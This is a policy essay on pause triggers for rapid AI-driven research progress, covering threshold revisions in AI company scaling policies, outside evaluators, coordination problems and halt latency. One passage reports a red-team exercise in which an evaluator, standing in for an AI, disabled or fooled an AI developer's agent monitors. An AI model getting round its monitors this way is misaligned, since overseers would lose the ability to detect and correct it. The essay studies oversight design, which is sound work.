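| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one | AI research could outpace safety testing | New limit |
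| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, now separate levels | To clarify which protections each level needs | Same thresholds, stricter minimum security for acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a full rewrite | Looser: no entry-level test |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI can replace the entire research staff, or progress doubles because of automation | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Mixed |
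| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must also be twice the fastest earlier pace, and further acceleration must be likely | Steady progress is not an explosion | Looser |

The February 2026 revision looks most like a case of moving a threshold because a model was close to reaching it. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the entry-level test.

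Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had advocated for the rewrite for about a year and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The change was therefore not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. The immediate loss was small, because crossing the old threshold would mainly have required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had the risks from misaligned models under control. Anthropic had already promised similar reports for its strongest models. But it gave up its only early warning based on what AI can do. The test it brought back in April required AI to replace the whole research staff instead of one junior employee.

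The April revision is harder to classify. Anthropic said the February wording could be read as doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had always meant the pace of progress. The revision made the rule clearer, but it also ruled out the interpretation under which the trigger would have fired first. Anthropic's staff were already reporting a fourfold gain in output in March.

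On the other hand, the acceleration test may have become easier to meet. The old threshold was a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in a year, while the new example was 81-fold. Part of the difference is that the old figure included a threefold yearly gain from improvements after training. Without it, the old threshold would have been about 138-fold, still higher than 81-fold.

The July revision made the threshold harder to reach in two ways. Anthropic now has to consider further acceleration likely, whereas before it was enough that the trend "could lead to" it. The revision also added a second baseline, Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. If that pace was 20% above the pace Anthropic would normally expect, progress now has to reach 2.4 times the expected pace instead of twice.

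Both changes make technical sense, since a temporary slow period should not make ordinary progress look like an explosion. But they took effect about five weeks before Anthropic published a report that put its speedup just below the threshold. Anthropic still declared the stricter threshold met in November, which is evidence against bad faith.

Companies have to be able to correct a badly written rule. To make it harder to use such corrections to avoid a pause, they could assess their models under both the old and the new wording for a year. If a model crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to explain publicly why it was not acting.

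### When the developer judges itself

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments and also propose changes to the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it.

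OpenAI's leadership likewise decides whether its models have crossed a threshold. The May 2026 critique of its framework pointed out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

OpenAI has since let METR evaluate a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, according to METR (2026). This gives an outsider a chance to find problems earlier, but not a vote on whether OpenAI has to halt.

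The critique also calls OpenAI's competitor clause an escape hatch. The clause lets the company relax safeguards that a rival lacks, as long as it stays more protective than the rival. Two companies with the same clause therefore could not keep undercutting each other. But if a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own a lot, and it would make the comparison itself.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By October 2024, about a year later, it had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. To do so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

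### What outside evaluators get to see

An evaluator can check a threshold decision only with access to the evidence behind it. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a draft internal review of that report, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

Working inside a company can reveal more than reading its documents. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

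Anthropic's current terms for reviewing risk reports are fairly generous. Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic can withhold material from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not publish confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they may criticize the company and must assess whether its public redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days, but METR's review of the August report was weeks late.

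The main weakness of these terms is that they guarantee an outside review only after Anthropic has made the decision that most needs checking. Anthropic has to commission a review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and if the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic invited METR earlier than that, and the trust can request a review, but neither is required. Since July, Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers, so no single outsider has to see all of it.

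METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and after discussions with the company, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see what METR's criticism had changed.

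Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can say how much they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR could not say the same of its October assessment of Anthropic's speedup. Anthropic's plan to have several organizations verify its figures would make the public less dependent on one group's judgment, provided the evaluators can publish their disagreements.

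### Choosing a decider

The developer has the most information but also the most to lose from a pause. The alternatives each have a different weakness:

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees all the data and internal models | Low, since it pays for the pause | Potentially days, but Anthropic took about three months |
| Evaluator with inside access | Good if the company cooperates | Moderate, since it needs to be invited back | Weeks; METR's assessment took 11 |
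| Expert panel | Broad expertise, but others must supply the data | High if members have no stake in the companies | Fast only if it already has the data |
| Regulator | Limited now, but a law could require disclosure | High from companies, less so from politicians | Probably slow without a process agreed in advance |

An evaluator with inside access seems best placed to make the first decision, because a panel or regulator would need much of the same data. The developer should also be able to declare that the threshold has been met, but not to overrule an evaluator who thinks it has. If they disagreed, a short pause could begin while a panel or regulator settled the dispute. The evaluator would need guaranteed access and funding independent of the developer, or it would have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

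A regulator can bind every developer, including those that never invite an evaluator. But it may still adopt the companies' definitions. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a threshold that a company loosens today could influence what the law requires later.

### Would a vague standard be harder to game?

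If a trigger is a precise number, a company knows exactly how far it can go. Under a 2x threshold, a company at 1.97x can carry on and spend its effort on staying below the line. If companies instead had to pause when AI sped up research so much that people could no longer properly check the work, they would have no figure to stay under, and splitting the research among three models would not help them avoid a pause. Lawyers face a similar choice between precise rules and broader standards.

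Anthropic moved toward a standard in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached the next safety level for autonomy if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and Anthropic listed five examples of these tasks. From 2024, Anthropic had to argue that each model was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. The company reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

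In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. This trigger was looser in one respect than one that fires automatically on a test result, but it put the burden of proof on the company. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so a trigger that required such evidence would not have fired.

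A vague standard makes it harder for companies to plan training runs and for competitors to know whether a promise has been kept. Two deciders applying it honestly can also reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A developer that does its own interpreting has more freedom under a vague standard than under a numerical threshold, so the standard needs an independent decider much more.

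A trigger could use both a number and a standard. The number would set the latest point at which a pause must begin. An independent evaluator could apply the standard to start the pause earlier, but never to postpone it.

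## Would a trigger make people agree that it is time to stop?

Even if an evaluator announced that AI progress had crossed a threshold, every company could carry on while it waited to see what the others did. A pause that covers several developers depends on what each expects the others to do. A trigger therefore has to get people to act together as well as measure the right thing, and there is a well-known argument that nothing that happens in AI will ever get them to do so.

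### No fire alarm

The argument comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, notes that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings but sit still when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He thinks people respond to the alarm because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

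He relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. Of eight groups of three real participants, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

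If three people each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in about 98% of groups. Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. With so few groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%. Yudkowsky thinks each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so each sees the others looking calm.

A fire alarm avoids this problem by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even when everyone knows something privately, that may not be enough for them to act on.

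Suppose two AI companies each gain 10 if both pause. A company that pauses alone loses 20, and one that carries on gets 0. If a company thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, its expected gain from pausing is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. Now suppose both companies have found signs of an intelligence explosion in their own data, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other has found them too. Because 60% is below two thirds, both carry on.

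Now someone leaks company B's findings to company A. A knows that B has seen the danger, but B doesn't know about the leak, so its estimate stays at 60%. B will carry on, and because A can work this out, A will too. Even if B had also secretly obtained A's findings, neither would stop as long as neither suspected that the other had its findings. A public announcement would change this, because each company would know that the other had heard it. They could then both pause, though they could also both carry on if each expected the other to.

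Yudkowsky argues that no event in AI can serve as such an announcement, because people will always be able to argue about what it means. Some people had thought that a computer would need progress toward AGI to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked. Near misses have the same problem. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because an incident that alarms one person looks like a minor, easily patched bug to another.

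Rapid progress can also make single events harder to notice. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that big leaps in capability now come from month to month, which looks like steady progress to people who only read the headlines. These readers can't tell fast progress from much faster progress.

Yudkowsky also predicted that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. That prediction has held up less well, since by the fall of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly proposing limits on AI development, and no single event had made it respectable to do so. But so far he has been right that no advance in AI would bring agreement that it was time to stop.

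### Leaving without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others might think them fearful, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once a person in a vest told them to go. If everyone knows that people often ignore alarms, an alarm can hardly make it common knowledge that leaving is fine.

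Footage of a few people is weaker evidence than the 1968 experiment. But that experiment compared people alone with people in groups. It did not compare smoke with an alarm, so it shows that being with others makes people less likely to act cautiously, but not what would change that. Latané and Darley also favored a slightly different explanation, that people take others' calm as a sign that there is no danger. If they were right, an alarm has to convince people of the danger as well as give them permission to leave.

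Grace adds that people often act on a risk without an alarm. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and bans in several countries seem to have followed. A smaller group of worried people had already been investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a few scientists. It grew despite opposition from colleagues and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. In Grace's account, evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and others then find it easier to do the same.

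This seems a better description of how societies respond to most dangers, including AI so far. It is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, which, unlike ozone depletion, might become ten times faster each year while scientists argue about it. Grace concedes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

### An alarm that people build

Grace also observes that fire alarms are man-made. People decided how much smoke should set them off and taught occupants what the noise means. Yudkowsky's argument is about AI developments, so it does not rule out an alarm that people agree on beforehand, and a pause trigger could be one.

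A trigger would make stopping less embarrassing. An executive who would look nervous stopping a training run because of a bad feeling could instead point to a promise the company had already made. Grace gives an everyday example, in which someone says they aren't worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. People who write such a rule long before an emergency also have less reason to hide their fear.

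A trigger would also let people agree that it had been met while they still disputed whether an intelligence explosion was under way. This is part of the case for the expert panel mentioned earlier. Forethought argues that the panel's declaration would turn a gradual process into a "step-change" that politicians could act on.

### Does a known threshold make groups cooperate?

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this with laboratory games about climate tipping points. Players had to contribute enough together to avoid a loss that would hit everyone. Groups mostly cooperated when they knew the threshold and mostly failed when it was uncertain.

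A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Ten people have €40 each and can pay into a fund that gives no refunds. If the fund falls short of a threshold, everyone loses €20. Suppose they know the threshold is €100. If nine of them pay €10 each, it makes sense for the tenth to pay €10 to avoid losing €20.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €50 to €150. One more euro lowers the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point, which is worth only 20 cents to the payer, so each person does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do. The group then loses €200 that it could have saved by paying €150. If the range were only €95 to €105, a euro within it would be worth €2 to the payer, and cooperation could work again. In this game, the incentive changes when the range is €20 wide.

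Crossing the known threshold in the game causes the loss, but nothing in particular happens to an AI company when its speedup passes an agreed pause trigger of 2x. Nobody knows at what speed people would lose control, and writing "2x" into an agreement doesn't reduce that uncertainty. For the number to work as the threshold does in the game, somebody has to attach a consequence to it, such as a large fine or the loss of access to new chips.

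The players also differ from AI developers. They are on an equal footing and play for small sums, whereas the leading AI company might gain enormously by crossing the line first, and some of its competitors may not believe that a dangerous threshold exists. Other differences could make it easier for developers to cooperate, since there are only a few leading ones, they deal with one another for years, and governments can bind them. The experiments are a good reason to prefer one known line to a vague zone of concern, but we can't use them to estimate how often companies would stop at it.

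### Experts would hear different things

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 who had very different ideas of what would show that AI progress was taking off. One would look for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Others suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error, a model that could train another model almost unaided, or companies keeping their most advanced systems to themselves. One was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours.

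AI has since reached the 40-hour horizon, and the tenfold gain may have occurred too, if Cotra's rough estimate is right. Neither led to agreement that an intelligence explosion had begun.

The interviews also suggest that researchers face the social pressure of the smoke-filled room, though it differs between workplaces. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Pressure may distort views at the companies too, since they have investors to impress and tend to attract believers. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of which views researchers hold than of how common those views are.

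The wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but it took 121 years to reach the same chance for every *occupation*. One commenter suspects that earlier questions about particular jobs raised the second figure. Either way, a panel that has to declare the start of an intelligence explosion should settle the exact question in advance.

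More data may not make the experts agree. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people who expected slow progress could cite models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools, which would soon improve. The workshop report's "explosion" and "fizzle" scenarios also begin the same way, with AI taking over more and more of the research.

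The same observation can even widen a disagreement. Say a believer puts the chance of an explosion at 80% and a skeptic puts it at 10%. AI's share of research tasks then doubles. The believer thinks this is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not, and moves to 92%. The skeptic thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, because AI would take over the easy tasks first either way, and moves to 11%. Both reason correctly from their own assumptions, yet the gap between them grows from 70 to 81 percentage points.

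People who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is could still agree on a trigger for a pause. Despite such disagreement, most participants in the workshop thought an explosion was possible and worth preparing for. Skeptics should also see little to lose in promising to pause at a point they think AI will never reach. But it is difficult to find a point that skeptics think AI won't reach and believers think is early enough.

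Yudkowsky once tried something similar with a panel of prominent AI researchers who agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding. A company could ask its own skeptics the same question about AI research and use their answers as thresholds. One commenter on the essay suggests that it should also ask how much warning each answer would give, because the skeptics could otherwise name something that happens only when it is too late.

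### A number, an announcer and a drill

A trigger can work as an alarm only if everyone can see the number. Anthropic left the estimate of just under 2x out of its public report in August, so other developers could not have coordinated around it.

A single public number will be crude. One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A smoke detector is crude too, since burned toast can set it off. People put up with false alarms because they only have to spend a few minutes outside, which is another reason for a trigger to start with a short pause.

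People also need to know in advance who will announce that the number has been reached, and where. A competitor that read the declaration in Anthropic's share prospectus could not assume that the others had seen it. Grace thinks a statement by a famous scientist such as Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than any AI breakthrough is, because someone else has taken responsibility for the judgment. An announcer with a known role could take that responsibility more reliably than a celebrity who chose to speak.

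The response also needs to be specific. As Grace puts it, the same news can lead one person to look around and another to jump out of the window, so an alarm whose only message is "be careful" leaves everyone to judge how much caution looks reasonable. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that people obey fire alarms largely because they did fire drills at school. AI developers could hold drills too. The announcer would send a test signal on an unannounced day, and each company would stop a training run for an hour and publicly confirm that it had.

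In the example of the two companies, each had to be more than two thirds sure that the other would pause. Several successful drills would give them some reason for that confidence. But a company loses very little by stopping for an hour, so the drills would be better evidence that a competitor knows how to pause than that it would stay paused for months.

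## How much progress happens between detection and a halt?

A drill would test only the last step of a real halt, when the company stops the training runs and experiments under way. Before that, someone has to gather and analyze data on the pace of progress, and the company has to decide that it has met the threshold and tell others. A panel or regulator may then have to decide as well. Latency is the time from when the threshold is crossed to an effective halt, and progress continues throughout.

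### How long each stage takes

METR's assessment of Anthropic's speedup is the best record of the first two stages. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published the results a week later. They gathered and analyzed the data in those 11 weeks. A second assessment would probably go faster, but a company that had not invited the evaluator could slow it down considerably.

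Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, which was 12 days after METR finished its work and 90 days after METR started. No rule set a deadline for this internal decision.

The next stage is disclosure. Anthropic's regular risk reports come out every three to six months, according to AI News. Large developers must report critical safety incidents much sooner, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and 15 days under California's SB 53. Crossing a research threshold is not in itself such an incident, so neither deadline would apply to a company whose progress had doubled without anything going wrong.

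Outside review takes more time. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, more than two months after the report.

Nobody knows how long an outside decision would take, because no regulator has ordered such a halt. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the whole field. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, however, that the US government could impose a pause on American companies with little setup time. The two views are compatible, since a crude pause in one country needs far fewer tools than an international one. If a US pause does need little setup, the delay before it would come mostly from politics.

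Stopping the work is probably the shortest stage. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so they can interrupt a run and resume it later without losing much. But a company would also have to find and stop thousands of smaller experiments, many of them run by AI agents, and no company has published how long that would take.

Even if the outside decision and the shutdown had been instant, the process at Anthropic would have taken three months. Six months seems a reasonable guess for a process that also includes a regulator, and it could easily take longer.

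### Adding up the progress

If progress is still accelerating, a delay of six months brings more than six months' worth of progress at the current speed. The total is

progress during the delay = (m × D / ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1)

Here m is the starting speed as a multiple of the baseline, D is the speed's doubling time in months, and L is the delay in months. The result is in months of progress at the baseline speed.

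Suppose progress is twice as fast as the baseline when it crosses the threshold, its speed doubles every six months, and the halt comes six months later, when progress is four times as fast as the baseline. The formula gives about 17 months of progress at the baseline rate between the threshold and the halt, compared with 12 if the speed had stayed at 2x. A trigger would need a safety margin of that size, and a larger one if averaging had already delayed the measurement.

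The result is proportional to the measured speedup, m, so a given percentage error in m produces the same percentage error in the result. Over the range of 1.1x to 2.9x that Lorica reports, the same six-month delay would allow about 10 to 25 months of progress.

The doubling time matters more as the delay gets longer. This table shows the months of baseline progress for a starting speed of 2x:

| Speed of progress | 2-week delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 9-month delay |
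|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Stays at 2x | 0.9 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 0.9 | 6.6 | 14 | 24 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 0.9 | 7.2 | 17 | 32 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 1.0 | 8.7 | 26 | 61 |

The fastest case brings more than four times as much progress as the slowest when the delay is nine months, but all five cases bring nearly the same amount when it is two weeks. A developer that could halt within two weeks would hardly need to know how fast progress was accelerating.

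### Which doubling time is right?

Published models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human experts to far surpassing them, differ widely. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates of *r*, the pace of progress would double every five to six months once AI does all the research. But *r* could also be below 1, in which case the pace would fall, as in the first row of the table.

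A single assumption can change a forecast by more than a year. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing which small-scale results will hold in a large training run, which researchers can check by doing the run. The other is knowing whether a gain on a measured task will be useful in practice, which is much harder to check.

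If AI improves equally quickly at both kinds, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work by June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027. If AI improves only a sixth as fast at the second kind, the predicted date is February 2029. The slower assumption fits the evidence that AI still does poorly on open-ended research, but nobody has measured either rate well enough to establish which assumption is right.

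These models forecast dates, so their results can't be directly converted into a doubling time for the formula. But the results suggest that a trigger should work for most of the table's rows.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that different expectations about takeoff speed also explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many of the people who are less worried now expect human-level AI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. They may therefore see little harm in a few months' delay between detection and a halt, while people who expect a fast takeoff would expect control to be lost in that time.

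### What has to stop?

The formula assumes that progress ends with the halt. Whether it does depends on what the company has to stop. If it only has to stop large training runs, the most visible part of the process, researchers can still look for better algorithms, test them in small experiments, and use existing models to do both.

Algorithms could keep improving during a halt that stops only large training runs. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, they improve 27-fold in a year. At that pace, they would be about five times as efficient after a six-month halt, and the first model trained afterward could immediately make up much of the delayed progress. The pace would probably slow without new models to help, but even the normal threefold yearly gain would make algorithms 1.7 times as efficient over the six months.

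The strictest option that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States would have companies use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers and leave the rest idle. This would end both training and experiments, but companies would still earn revenue.

Some progress could continue after a halt. Engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. Before the pause began, a company could also generate a large stock of training data to use afterwards. If a less strict rule left companies some computing power for training, they could also have a customer generate the data for them. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

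A longer halt has to allow safety research. The project's next option reserves 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then help its competitors too.

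Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would act directly on the feedback loop, but auditors would have to decide when a model was assisting with AI research, which may be difficult when the same agents write code for everything a company does.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, propose an international agreement that would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. A pause needs roughly the same scope. If it leaves out research, it mainly postpones the next model. Companies and governments will also be far less willing to accept a pause that shuts down products customers already use.

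### Six weeks without pretraining

A narrow halt may achieve little. Anthropic decided to delay pretraining by six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If so, progress makes up for more than 90% of the delay.

The estimate comes from a simulation of the feedback loop. In the model, people and AI use computing power to run experiments, and how much they learn depends on their research taste, or judgment about which experiments are worth running. The results improve the algorithms, which lead to more capable AI with better taste. ronbodkin reports that AI's taste in this model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Computing power grows by about 180% per year regardless of how fast progress is.

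Delaying one pretraining run interrupts very little of this loop, because research and development continue with the existing models and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. As a rough illustration, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set research back by about two and a half days.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The error could be larger if dangerous capabilities depend on one particular large run, because real progress comes partly in jumps. If nothing else could make up for the missing run, the delay would be the full six weeks.

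The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to other projects, including work on alignment. The reassignment slows the research itself, so it could have a larger effect than the delay.

Anthropic's chief executive sees six weeks as a long time. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the argument that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate. A company that releases a model six weeks late can lose much of its lead, even if the delay hardly changes when the field reaches a dangerous level.

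A much shorter wait may delay progress more if it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if companies kept it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both sets of results depend on the same assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

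Critics want Anthropic to slow down much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometers per hour to 85. That is a fair criticism of the 14-day wait as a way to buy time, but Lifland points out that the wait also gives the company practice at withholding a finished model from its own researchers.

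### Ways to shorten the delay

Continuous monitoring would save the most time in the first two stages. An evaluator already inside the company, with access to its data, could update an estimate every month instead of starting an 11-week project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law that would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports this. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing the auditors and negotiating their access before any rule takes effect. AI auditors could help them too, since a company can protect its secrets by erasing an AI auditor's memory after an inspection.

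The logs Anthropic plans to keep of its development work would also help. If both measures worked, the data would be available almost immediately, though interpreting them would still take time.

Companies and governments can also make decisions in advance. The AI Futures Project recommends testing its proposals now so that they are ready when needed. One such test would reserve 5% to 20% of a company's computing power for safety research. The project also warns against waiting for everyone to agree that AI has reached a milestone, because AI may have passed more dangerous ones by then. If a rule already specifies which work stops, people don't have to argue about that, but they can still dispute whether the threshold has been met.

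An automatic hold starts before that dispute. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, a short code that identifies the exact file without revealing its contents. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a particular version, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

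The proposal lets developers continue training during the wait. Stopping training too would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and algorithms would continue to improve anyway. The hold is therefore much narrower than a pause, but it can take effect without proof that an intelligence explosion has begun.

The hold should last as long as the evaluators need. METR's assessment took 77 days, so a 14-day hold would have ended less than a fifth of the way through, while a 90-day hold would have covered all of it. Evaluators who monitored the company continuously might need only two weeks.

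During a hold, researchers can still use the older models, so progress continues, but the newest model cannot speed it up further. In the six-month example, holds that kept the pace at 2x until the halt would reduce the progress made during the delay from 17 months to 12.

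## What do reactor trips, market halts and trial stopping rules teach?

A long delay does less harm if the trigger fires early enough to allow for it, which is how nuclear engineers set automatic shutdowns. Stock exchanges and medical researchers also have rules for stopping something valuable on uncertain evidence. Exchanges have learned how traders behave when a halt is near, and medical researchers have learned how often repeated checks raise false alarms.

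### Reactors: stopping short of the limit

A reactor trip is an automatic shutdown that inserts control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction. US regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, start from a safety limit. This is the value of an important quantity, such as coolant pressure, beyond which the barriers that hold in the radioactivity might fail. If a reactor exceeds the limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The automatic trip has to act early enough to keep the reactor from reaching the limit.

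Engineers work backward from the safety limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units of pressure, and pressure could rise by 5 units after a trip starts but before the rods take effect. The trip then has to start by 95, which engineers call the analytical limit. If the sensor might read 3 units too low, the setpoint (the reading at which the system acts) can be no higher than 92.

Under NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the allowance for random errors should be large enough that engineers are 95% confident it covers at least 95% of them. If they have too little data to calculate this, they must choose a value large enough to bound the error and document their reasons.

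The allowance also has to cover drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations. Suppose a sensor drifts by up to 0.25% every six months and technicians recalibrate it every two years. The total drift could be 1% if every drift goes the same way, or about 0.5% if the drifts are random and partly cancel out. The NRC and the industry have long discussed which calculation is right.

In the foreword to its setpoint standard, the engineering society ISA (2000) recalls that some early reactors had no margin because their trip setpoints were equal to the limit. Other setpoints were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them past it, and the trip could no longer work.

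AI triggers have similar faults. Anthropic compares its estimate with a threshold of 2x but states no allowance for error. A trigger set at a two-month time horizon would have been far outside the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure in early 2026.

### Four sensors and a vote

A sensor can also fail completely. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, explains why one common reactor design has four sensors for each quantity and trips when any two agree. A single fault can prevent a necessary trip if there is only one sensor, or cause a needless trip if there are two and either can trip the reactor. Three sensors, two of which must agree, prevent both problems. The fourth lets technicians take one out of service for testing and still have three.

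For illustration, suppose each sensor misses a real danger 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others:

| Sensors that must agree | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.4% | 5.2% |

Real reactor sensors are far more reliable than those in the table, but measures of AI progress may not be. A voting rule could combine benchmark trends, trials of labor uplift and estimates of algorithmic efficiency to decide whether a trigger has fired. Voting would help less here than it does for the sensors in the table, because these measures track different things and often rely on data from the same company.

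Other features of the reactor's design would carry over more easily. It uses separate sensors for protection and for everyday control, so a fault in the controls cannot disable the trip. An AI company could likewise reserve some tests for the trigger and never use them to develop models.

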